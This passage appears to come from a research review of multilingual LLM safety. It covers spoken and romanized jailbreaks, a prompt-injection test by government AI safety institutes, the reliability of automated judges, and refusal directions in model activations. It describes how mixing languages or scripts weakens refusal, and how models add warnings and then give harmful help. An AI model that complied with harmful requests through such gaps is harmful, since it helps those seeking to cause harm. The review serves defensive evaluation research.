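Spoken prompts can mix languages without involving spelling or script. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine models that accept recorded speech, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They used a synthetic voice to produce each request in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in ten mixtures of two of these languages. A speaker of all five languages checked the recordings.

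GPT-4.1 sorted the replies to harmful requests into refusals, harmful answers and deflections, which are off-topic replies that neither refuse nor help. The researchers sorted the replies to harmless requests similarly. The table gives averages across the nine models.

| Request and reply | One language (%) | English and another (%) | Two non-English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 81.5 | 79.3 | 69.8 |
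| Harmful, deflected | 2.0 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| Harmful, answered | 16.4 | 17.0 | 20.9 |
| Harmless, refused | 24.6 | 24.8 | 27.3 |
| Harmless, deflected | 4.6 | 7.4 | 16.7 |
| Harmless, answered | 70.9 | 67.6 | 55.7 |

Models answered 55.7% of harmless requests when the recording mixed two non-English languages, down from 70.9% in a single language, which shows that they understand mixed speech less well. Harmful answers still became more common, although poorer understanding alone should have made them rarer, because a model that can't follow a request can't give an on-topic harmful answer to it. Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that safety fails separately from comprehension.

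The refusal rates for harmless requests strengthen their case. In the translation results for Llama and Olmo, some of the apparent loss of safety could have come from the models refusing fewer requests of any kind. Here the models refused slightly more harmless requests and clearly fewer harmful ones. The gap between the two refusal rates shrank from 57 percentage points to 42, so on average the models got worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. That is more worrying for manipulation restraint than a general drop in refusals.

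The effect is modest, though. Mixing English with one other language made almost no difference to the rate of harmful answers, and more than half of the refusals lost in the non-English mixtures became deflections. The single-language average also includes English, where most models did best. Even if English had produced no harmful answers, the average for the other four languages would be 20.5%, just below the 20.9% for mixtures of them. So mixing those languages still raises the rate of harmful answers on average, but by less than the table suggests. The results on harmless requests also don't rule out the possibility that models understood the topic of a mixed prompt but missed its intent.

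Results vary widely between models. GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 16.8%, and Gemma 3n's rose from 4.6% to 14.2%. The rate for SALMONN, an older open model, fell from 24.8% to 10.7%, but the model answered only 12.7% of harmless requests in the non-English mixtures. Voxtral, from the French company Mistral, gave harmful answers nearly half the time whether or not the languages were mixed. It solved 72.9% of a set of spoken mathematics problems, so poor understanding is unlikely to explain its harmful answers.

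Ceccatelli and colleagues also added meaningless invented words to the recordings. In the single-language recordings, harmful answers rose from 16.4% to 23.6% when the most invented words were added, a larger increase than mixing languages produced. Strange input seems to weaken refusal even without a second language.

### The same words in another script

To isolate the effect of script, researchers have to keep the language and wording fixed. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) did this for Bengali (Bangla) by giving six models 1,351 unsafe prompts in Bengali script and in Latin letters. It also tested a code-mixed form of the prompts, with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The appropriate response was a useful answer to prompts that were merely offensive and a refusal for the rest. Models responded appropriately to 78.3% of the prompts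 in Bengali script, 77.0% in mixed form and 68.0% in Latin letters.

That average combines two reactions to romanization. The middle columns below show the share of harmful requests each model complied with. The last two show the share of offensive prompts it handled well, which is a rough check on whether it understood them.

| Model | Complied, Bengali script (%) | Complied, mixed (%) | Complied, romanized (%) | Offensive handled well, Bengali script (%) | Offensive handled well, romanized (%) |
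|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2 | 41.1 | 40.5 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 80.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 23.3 | 29.6 | 76.4 | 73.3 |
| Command A+ | 32.0 | 34.9 | 17.8 | 71.0 | 25.2 |
| TigerLLM | 39.8 | 35.4 | 21.9 | 75.8 | 32.8 |

The first four models could process romanized Bengali, and they complied with harmful requests written in it more often, by about five percentage points on average. Command A+ and TigerLLM, a model built for Bengali, complied far less often, but they also stopped giving sensible replies to the offensive prompts. They look safer mostly because they could not process the romanized text. These results fit the prediction that harm peaks at moderate competence.

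Mixing other languages into Bengali barely changed compliance, which averaged 35.8% in Bengali script and 36.6% in mixed form. Banerjee and colleagues found much larger increases, including for Bengali, but their baseline was English. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, but it suggests that much of the increase they found came from moving away from English, and that mixing added little.

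Kabir and colleagues generated the romanized and mixed prompts automatically and did not check them by hand. The spelling in these prompts is more consistent than real users' spelling. The compliance rates are also less certain than the rates of appropriate response, because the two automated judges agreed on whether a reply complied in only 48.2% of cases. A third model settled the disagreements.

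When the researchers asked the same six models to classify the prompts, the models labelled 47.0% of the unsafe ones as safe when written in Bengali script and 63.4% when written in Latin letters. Romanized Bengali has no standard spelling, and some vowels and consonants that have separate letters in Bengali script are spelled the same way in Latin letters. The researchers suspect that this ambiguity leads models to misread requests or mistake harmful ones for harmless ones.

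A second script comparison gave a similar result. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured whether a model agrees to fetch a web page for a harmful request, a decision it makes before writing any answer. Romanizing Hindi and Chinese requests without changing their content made four closed models fetch the page more often. The number of bytes per character, a rough guide to how finely a model may have to split a script, did not predict the size of the effect, so word splitting alone is a doubtful explanation.

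*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports attack success on harmless tasks placed inside adversarial instructions. Across twelve South Asian languages, success fell from 75.5% in native script to 41.6% in romanized form, and to 48.8% when lines in the two scripts alternated. Models had to reply in a fixed format that let them refuse, and a malformed reply counted as abstaining. The fall seems to contradict both earlier results, but it may mean that models refused more of the harmless tasks or made more formatting errors. It does not show that they refuse harmful requests more often when those are written in Latin letters.

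Kabir and colleagues trained a small safety classifier that provides the most direct evidence that missing training examples matter. When trained only on Bengali script, it scored 87.2 out of 100 on prompts in that script and 39.4 on the same prompts romanized. When trained on all three forms, it scored 84.4 on the romanized prompts. A classifier is much simpler than a chatbot, but if chatbots learn in a similar way, safety examples in Bengali script would do little to protect someone who types Bengali in Latin letters.

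## Grading by native speakers and the reliability of automated judges

An attack success rate depends on who decides whether a reply is unsafe. In most recent studies of refusal across languages, an automated judge graded the replies, and native speakers mostly checked the prompts rather than the grades. A group of government AI safety institutes has since had speakers of each language grade the replies and compared their grades with an automated judge's.

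### A joint test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with public bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Persian, Swahili and Telugu. The results predate the 2026 paper, since the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) had already presented the exercise in Paris in February 2025.

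The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. The full English set has 699 prompts: 148 on privacy, 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, and 251 in a category labelled jailbreaking. The jailbreaking prompts are prompt injections, which try to make a model ignore an earlier instruction, such as to keep a password secret. Some prompts in the set are harmless. The Canadian team used only part of the set in Cantonese and Persian, and left out the injections.

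Graders accepted a reply if it was relevant and did not enable harm. When a grader and the judge disagreed, the grader's verdict counted. On average, graders accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's (the researchers did not say which was which). Acceptance rates in other languages were usually slightly lower than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of it. Acceptance was above 80% for the better model and above 60% for the weaker one.

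Acceptability varied more between harm categories than between languages. Models did worst on injections and, in most languages, best on intellectual property. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of the injections, while in Mandarin the two models gave acceptable replies to 65% and 67%. The Japanese team found that injections succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% and 23%. On 400 requests about privacy, intellectual property and crime, the Japanese graders accepted about 80% of one model's replies and 93% of the other's. On privacy, by contrast, English acceptability was about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below it for the other.

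### Warnings followed by help

In several languages, including Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. When someone asked in French how to take the security tag off a shirt without setting off the alarm, a model warned that this could be illegal and then listed ways to do it. Both models declined a request in English about running an advertising campaign with a fake video of a brand's spokesperson. When asked in Telugu, one of them gave a step-by-step procedure and ended with a short passage on ethics, and the judge accepted the reply because of that passage.

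A yes-or-no refusal score doesn't suit a reply that opens with a warning and then complies. If a grader goes by the opening sentence, the warning counts as a refusal and the model looks safer than it is. Vij and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling graders that a reply which complied at any point was not a refusal. Even under that rule, a refusal rate is a poor measure of safety, because many acceptable replies aren't refusals. In French, the two models refused about 60% of the prompts, and graders judged more than 80% of the other replies acceptable.

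Refusals take different forms in different languages, too. Persian replies often began with an explanation or suggested a legal alternative, and some never stated a refusal. The judge detected Persian refusals only when they came at the beginning. The participants saw similar indirectness in French, Japanese and Korean, which they attributed to politeness. Counting only explicit refusals would underestimate how cautious the models were in these languages. In Swahili, the judge mostly made the opposite error, labelling far more replies as refusals than the graders did.

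The Telugu grader marked many replies as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question. Models also often answered in the wrong language. One replied to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and one wrote 62% of its replies to the 400 Japanese requests in English. The Telugu results therefore partly measure the safety of models' English replies to Telugu prompts.

### Disagreements between the judge and the graders

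The table shows how often the judge's verdict differed from the human one.

| Language | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9 |
| Telugu | 15.0 |
| Mandarin | 10.6 |
| Persian | 8.9 |
| French | 8.3 |
| Korean | 6.7 |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5 or less each |

These rates don't follow the amount of text available in each language. Japanese has plenty and has the highest rate, while Swahili is in the lowest group. Differences between graders may explain some of the variation. Most languages had very few graders, and Telugu and Persian had one each, so a strict grader in one country and a lenient one in another could produce a similar pattern. The Korean team used four reviewers, who sometimes disagreed sharply, and some of them changed their verdicts on a second reading.

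The rates also seem to include disagreements about both acceptability and refusal. The French team reports that the judge and the graders agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, so most of the 8.3% disagreement was probably about whether a reply was a refusal.

The Japanese team published a fuller breakdown for the 400 requests, which shows how misleading a high rate of agreement can be.

| Japanese replies (400 per model) | First model | Second model |
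|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to graders | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, rejected by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals, according to graders | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, recognised by the judge | 67 | 150 |

The automated judge and the native-speaker graders agreed on acceptability for 90% of the first model's replies and 95% of the second's, but the judge missed about half of the first model's unacceptable replies and nearly two thirds of the second's. Agreement was high because most replies were acceptable and the judge accepted nearly everything. The judge rated 2.8% of the second model's replies unacceptable, compared with 7.5% for the graders.

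The judge never rejected a reply that the graders accepted, so the Japanese team considers it promising as a screening tool. But the graders could see the judge's verdicts while grading. They may have deferred to those verdicts in doubtful cases, which would make the true rate of disagreement higher than the measured rate.

Across the languages, native speakers and the judge disagreed most often about replies that gave a warning and then helped, which the judge often accepted. If adding a disclaimer is enough to make the judge accept a reply, the judge may also miss a manipulative cue in a friendly reply and so hide a gap between languages.

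### Why the gap with English looks small

A gap of 10 to 15% is much smaller than the 52-percentage-point gap between English and Zulu in Yong, Menghini and Bach's test of GPT-4, or the rises that Banerjee and colleagues found with code-mixed questions. It is less surprising given the 2026 translation results, where Olmo's average gap was about 14 points and several other models had almost none.

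Averaging across categories accounts for part of the difference. In French, the average gap was about one percentage point, but both models did 6 to 8 points better than in English on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on injections. One model's 37-point gap on Japanese injections is as large as many in the earlier studies. Harmless prompts also narrow the gap, since a model is likely to answer them acceptably in any language. But injections mainly test whether a model sticks to its instructions, and many contain no dangerous request, so poor results on them don't show that models fail to recognise harm in Japanese.

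The choice of languages probably matters as well. French, Japanese and Mandarin have large amounts of text, and the exercise included no language with as little as Hmong or Guarani. The models in the joint test also had less room to get worse than GPT-4, which had refused nearly everything in English. One of the two already followed about a quarter of the English injections.

Human grading is an unlikely explanation, because it probably made the gap larger. The automated judge disagreed with the graders on at most 5% of English replies, and in the Japanese breakdown every error it made about acceptability favoured the model. If the institutes had relied on the judge alone, Japanese would have looked closer to English. Counting useless replies as acceptable narrows the gap, but Yong, Menghini and Bach didn't count such replies as successful attacks either. The prompts, languages and models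 are more likely causes, but nobody has separated their effects by running both sets of prompts on the same models.

### Judges in 25 and 27 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges from different model families, compared with one in the joint exercise, on five tasks in 25 languages. The judges scored the same material in each language, so a reliable judge should have given the same verdict every time. Agreement across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Neither larger judges nor multilingual training directly improved consistency.

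In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested whether the instructions researchers give a judge affect its scores. They combined four open judges with nine prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or translating the instructions. The judges produced 1.07 million scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for translations, summaries, answers to questions and mathematical solutions in 27 languages. Most of these texts were reference answers written by people. Because every judge scored the same texts, any difference in scores between judges or strategies had to come from the grading.

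To compare the causes of variation, the researchers calculated for each factor

η² = SS(factor) / SS(total)

where SS is a sum of squared differences from the average score. The result is the share of the variation associated with that factor. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% and the choice of strategy for 1.2%. A further 5.6% came from the particular pairing of judge and strategy, because a strategy that raised one judge's scores could lower another's. Most of the variation had other sources, but the judge mattered far more on some tasks. On summaries, it accounted for 43.8%.

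Compared with plain English instructions, instructions translated into the language of the text raised the average score from Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 points and lowered the average from Aya Expanse, a model trained for multilingual use, by 0.32. Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points in Yoruba, 1.56 in Hausa and 1.20 in Swahili. Some of Gemma's rise looks like a correction, because it had given good texts unusually low scores under the English instructions. Poor translations may also explain some of the effect, because native speakers had checked the instructions in only some of the languages.

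On a set of African-language translations with human scores, Gemma's scores matched the human ones most closely when it was given the translated instructions (a correlation of 0.455), but the same instructions gave Aya its weakest match (0.219). So a prompt that improves one judge may worsen another, and even 0.455 is only a moderate correlation. Step-by-step reasoning gave the most consistent scores across languages, but not the closest match to human scores.

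Mehrabi and colleagues also report that the judges' rankings of the strategies agreed moderately for translations in high-resource languages (0.46) and hardly at all in low-resource ones (0.04). The amount of text available in a language only partly explains this difference, since agreement was 0.02 for Catalan, Persian and Arabic but 0.39 for Hausa and Swahili. They also found that kappa can drop towards zero when nearly all the scores are high, even if the raw scores mostly agree. This may have lowered Fu and Liu's figure too.

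Both experiments graded quality, and deciding whether a reply is safe may be easier. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in Indian languages, an automated judge and native speakers used the same guidelines and agreed closely on whether replies were safe. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two graders, was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. Agreement was lower on a finer scale. The Japanese figures from the joint exercise give a kappa of about 0.62 for one model and 0.52 for the other. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports more than 92% agreement across ten languages. This is encouraging but harder to interpret, because the Japanese judge also agreed with people more than 90% of the time on average and still missed over half of the harm.

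A judge can therefore work well in a low-resource language, but researchers have to check that it does. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review of 33 papers from ACL venues, found that they often don't. Twenty-three papers compared their judge with human or reference verdicts in at least one language, but some did so only in English, where a judge is least likely to fail. Eight made no such comparison, and three of those graded low-resource languages. Fifteen relied on a single family of judge models. Only four dealt with safety or toxicity. The papers that did test judges in low-resource languages found problems. In one, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when the human graders disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts.

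### Translated prompts that lose the harm

Even a perfect grader can't correct for a prompt whose meaning changed in translation. One English prompt in the joint exercise was about forging handwriting, but the Malay version used a verb that means "copy", which does not suggest a crime. Mistranslations like this one, and those in the Bengali prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test, can make a model look less safe than it is. Garbled prompts can make a model look safer than it is, because an irrelevant answer usually counts as safe. In one Telugu case, a model misread a pupil's name as part of a school's name and refused on privacy grounds, which would have been acceptable if the prompt had meant what the model took it to mean.

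Some of the unnatural wording came from the translation rules. Vij and colleagues told translators to leave personal names unchanged and to keep technical terms in English unless they were sure of the official equivalent. The Persian prompts therefore mixed Persian with English, and the Persian results partly reflect the mixed scripts. The prompts also used formal Persian, which differs substantially from the informal language people might use with a chatbot. The Telugu team translated some prompts from English versions of Japanese originals, so any mistake in the first translation carried over to the second.

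Other prompts were harmless because the law differed. The Cantonese team graded replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems expired in 2016. A prompt that treats copying *The Waste Land* as a violation therefore does not test whether a model refuses harmful requests there.

### Testing models and filters separately

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, addresses many of these problems in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The brief advises developers to validate a judge separately in every language and cultural context before relying on it, and to commission test prompts from native speakers who know the subject. It also recommends reporting results by language, script, type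 of harm and disagreement between graders, rather than as one overall score. The overall average in the joint exercise, for example, conceals the results on Japanese injections.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief covers attackers more than ordinary users. Because nobody can test thousands of languages in depth, the Forum proposes tiers of coverage, with a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. It recommends that tests of deliberate attacks cover more languages than tests of everyday use, and that they measure how much an answer adds to what a person could already do.

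The Forum also states that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and then only in a few high-resource ones. It gives no figures, but its members do this training, so the statement supports what outside researchers have had to infer.

A further recommendation is to test the model and the finished product separately. Developers often surround a model with filters, classifiers that block dangerous requests and replies. Filters can also have language gaps. If a product gives a harmful answer in Swahili, the model failed to refuse and any filter failed to catch the exchange, so the developer may need to retrain both. If the product blocks the request, a tester who sees only the final result can't tell whether the model would have refused without the filter. The Forum says it is still unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from models, filters or both.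 The joint exercise used open-weight models, so its results mostly reflect the models, but outside tests of closed products may measure the filter in one language and the model in another.

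## What the model's internal activations show

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, behavioural tests can't show whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it but answered anyway. A model that doesn't recognise harm in Swahili probably needs more training, while one that does may need only a modest adjustment.

Anyone who has a model's weights can look for the answer in its activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 do this across languages. Much of the apparent conflict between their conclusions comes from differences in what they measured.

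### Measuring harm inside a model

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. If the model responds differently to harmful and harmless prompts, the points for the two kinds of prompt should tend to lie in different regions.

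The harmfulness direction runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. To find it, researchers choose a layer, record the activation h(x) at the last token of each prompt x, and average the harmful prompts (μ_H) and the harmless ones (μ_N) separately. Then

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

where the double bars stand for length. Dividing by the length keeps the direction and discards the distance. The harmfulness score of any prompt is

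s(x) = h(x) · v

which measures how far along the direction its activation lies. A higher score means that the prompt looks more like the harmful ones.

Researchers can use a direction computed in one language to score prompts in another. They often measure how well the scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every Swahili score fell by the same amount, the AUC for Swahili would not change, even though a model that refused only above a fixed score would refuse fewer prompts.

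### Separation without refusal

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. Their prompts came from an extended version of PolyRefuse, a dataset that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by running English prompts through Google Translate. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts. Aziz, Hanif and Koto grouped the languages into tiers using the same web-share cut-offs as Deng and colleagues. The low tier consists of Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

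| Model | Harmful refused, high tier (%) | Harmful refused, medium tier (%) | Harmful refused, low tier (%) | Harmless refused, high tier (%) | Harmless refused, low tier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 1.1 | 9.8 |

In the low tier, the models refused fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones. A general reluctance to refuse would have lowered both refusal rates, though it could explain part of the translation results for Llama and Olmo. In the worst cases, the two rates were close. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba, and 4.4% and 5.4% in Amharic.

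Aziz and colleagues then computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the weakest cases. Several combinations of model and language had a high AUC but a low refusal rate, so the activations often contained information that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones even when the model answered the harmful ones.

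To test whether that information affects what the models do, the researchers removed the direction from the activations, and the models refused far fewer harmful prompts in high-resource languages. When they added it, refusals rose, including in low-resource languages. The direction therefore influences refusal. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages needed a larger addition to reach their highest refusal rate, which is consistent with their lower average scores in all three models. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the signal is usually present but often too weak to reach the range associated with refusal.

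The refusal rates depend on GPT-4o-mini, which graded the replies and was told to count garbled or irrelevant ones as failures to refuse. The 56% of harmful low-tier prompts that the models did not refuse therefore includes some that got useless replies. GPT-4o-mini also erred towards finding refusals. In a check of 600 low-tier replies, people agreed with its grades 92.5% of the time, and in 32 of the 45 disagreements it had marked a refusal where they had not. The AUC figures don't depend on these grades, because they use the prompts' original labels.

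### An invented example

A model could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well and still answer most of the harmful ones. Suppose, for example, that harmful prompts in English score 8 on average and harmless ones score 2, while the averages in a low-resource language are 4.5 and 0.5. All four sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above a threshold.

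| | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.97 |
| Harmful refused, threshold 5 | 98% | 37% |
| Harmless refused, threshold 5 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Harmful refused, threshold 2.5 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| Harmless refused, threshold 2.5 | 37% | 9% |

A threshold of 5 works well in English but misses nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts in the other language, even though these almost always score higher than harmless ones. With a threshold of 2.5, the model would refuse 91% of those harmful prompts. In English, the same threshold would make it refuse 37% of harmless prompts, so each language needs its own threshold.

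Lowering the threshold does not bring the second language up to the English standard. The scores have shifted downwards, but the gap between the two averages has also narrowed, from 6 to 4. If the scores had only shifted, a suitable threshold would have restored the full 98%. A weaker signal can therefore make a model both recognise harm less well and fail to act on harm it does recognise.

The example also doesn't reproduce one of the real results. At a threshold of 5, its refusal rate for harmless prompts falls from 2% in English to 0.1% in the other language, whereas in the three real models the rate rose from 1.1% to 9.8%. Yoruba accounts for part of that rise, but the low-tier rate is still 6.5% without it. Lower scores can't produce extra refusals of harmless prompts. Perhaps the models decline some requests because they can't understand them, which would be a separate problem.

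### Recalibration as a test

If low scores cause the failures, adjusting for them should restore refusal. Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from high-resource languages, using ten harm-related directions instead of one. They then set its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. When the classifier flagged a prompt as harmful, they strengthened the harmfulness direction while the model wrote its reply; otherwise, they removed the direction. None of this changed the model's weights.

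They measured selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. With the 32 examples of each kind, their method reached an average of 54.5 percentage points in the six low-resource languages, about 20 points above the unmodified models' 34.0. Two earlier methods of adjusting activations, CAST and AdaSteer, reached 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. CAST therefore left selectivity almost unchanged, while AdaSteer lowered it because it made the models refuse more than half of the harmless prompts.

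| Model | Selectivity, unmodified | Calibrated on high-resource languages only | With 32 target-language examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The adjustment raised the share of harmful prompts the models refused from 43.9% to 67.2%, closing about half of the gap with high-resource languages. For Qwen and Gemma, most of the improvement came without any examples in the target language. Llama got worse until the researchers supplied those examples, so its scores in high-resource languages were a poor guide to the right threshold in other languages. Accuracy on a multilingual test of general knowledge hardly changed.

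The remaining failures differ between models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 93.7% of the harmful prompts that the model still did not refuse, so better recognition would help. In Qwen, 67.8% of the remaining failures came after the classifier had correctly flagged the prompt and the researchers had strengthened the signal. This was clearest in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, yet Qwen still failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful Amharic prompts.

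Aziz and colleagues say that a complete absence of harm information cannot explain many of the failures, and the repair supports this moderate version of the claim. The title of their paper goes further and rules out representation failures altogether, but the weaker signal in low-resource languages is arguably a representation failure.

### What the score may be picking up

A high AUC shows that the activations differ between the two sets of prompts, but the difference may not reflect harmfulness. PolyRefuse takes its harmful prompts from AdvBench and two similar collections of malicious instructions, and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The two sets differ in subject and phrasing as well as harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers trained on activations to detect malicious prompts tend to learn trigger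 words and patterns of instruction, and that simple methods based on short sequences of words work about as well. Machine translation would carry many of those patterns into Khmer or Sinhala.

Aziz and colleagues partly addressed this by testing their classifiers on other harmful prompts. The best classifier for Gemma reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts) of 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety, which covers Indonesian and several regional languages and includes harms that local speakers wrote about. But the harmless prompts still came from PolyRefuse, so they continued to differ in style from the harmful ones. Direct requests for help with malicious acts were easier to detect than privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, where the harm is less obvious from the wording. The last two are closer to manipulation,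 but these tests don't show whether manipulation has a comparable signal.

A harder test would use harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) takes this approach and finds that harmfulness representations do degrade as language resources decrease. If that holds up, some of the high AUC values reflect how easy the comparison was.

A third possibility, besides failing to recognise harm or failing to act on it, is that the model doesn't understand what the user wants. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goals of 99.2% of harmful requests in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested are in the same size range. A model of this size might recognise the Amharic word for "bomb", and so give the prompt a high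 harmfulness score, without working out whether the user wants to build one or read about one.

Comprehension also affected how often the models gave harmful answers. Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the rate of harmful answers was similar in English (67.9%) and the lower-resource languages (71.0%) when the smaller models had understood the request. When they had not, the rate was lower in the lower-resource languages (53.7%) than in English (63.8%). Refusals made up 70.1% of the non-harmful replies in English and between 23.3% and 60.8% in the six other languages, with failed answers making up much of the rest.

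### Parallel directions and poor separation

The best-known support for the idea that models recognise harm less well outside English comes from Wang and colleagues, who created PolyRefuse. They looked for a refusal direction using nearly the same subtraction of averages as before, but first discarded harmful prompts that the model seemed unlikely to refuse. The directions were approximately parallel across 14 languages. Removing a direction found in English, German, Chinese or Thai weakened refusal in the other languages, and adding one strengthened it. For example, adding the English direction to Gemma reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

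If the languages share a refusal direction, why does refusal fail in some of them? Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful and harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be the average distance to other prompts in its own group and b the average distance to prompts in the other group. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

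which is close to 1 for tight, distant groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Llama's average was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. The differences were smaller for Gemma, at 0.31, 0.29 and 0.28.

The silhouette scores don't predict refusal well in this study. Llama complied with 3.5% of harmful prompts in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, yet its silhouette score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group lies close to the harmless one. That may be right, but it means that the score alone gives the argument little support.

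Low silhouette scores are also compatible with the high AUC values that Aziz and colleagues found in the same three models. Distances between prompts depend on everything that varies among them, including topic and style. If German prompts vary more in ways unrelated to harm, the average distance within a group (*a*) rises and the silhouette score falls, while the order of prompts along the harmfulness direction can stay the same. The two studies agree on where the failures lie. Wang and colleagues found that the harmful prompts a model answered sat between the harmless group and the harmful prompts it refused, as one would expect of prompts with low harmfulness scores.

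The two studies do disagree about Gemma's behaviour, most likely because they graded its replies differently. Both gave Gemma 572 harmful Yoruba prompts from PolyRefuse. Wang and colleagues translated the replies into English, graded them with an automated judge called WildGuard, and counted compliance with 56.6% of the prompts. Aziz and colleagues' judge marked 33.4% of the replies as failures to refuse.

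### Languages with less text than Yoruba

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among Wang and colleagues' 14. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Joshi and colleagues' resource classification puts Belarusian in class 3, the same as Thai, and Bashkir and Tajik in class 1, below Yoruba.

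| Language | Complied with harmful prompts (%) | Silhouette score | Complied after adding the English direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 0.356 | not reported |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 | not reported |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 | 43 |

Here refusal falls as separation falls, apart from a slight reversal between Bashkir and Tajik. This is better evidence for weak recognition than the silhouette scores in the original study. The last column shows that the model can still refuse in these languages, since it refused more than half of the harmful Bashkir and Tajik prompts once it received the English signal. The signal was less effective there than in Belarusian, where it almost eliminated compliance.

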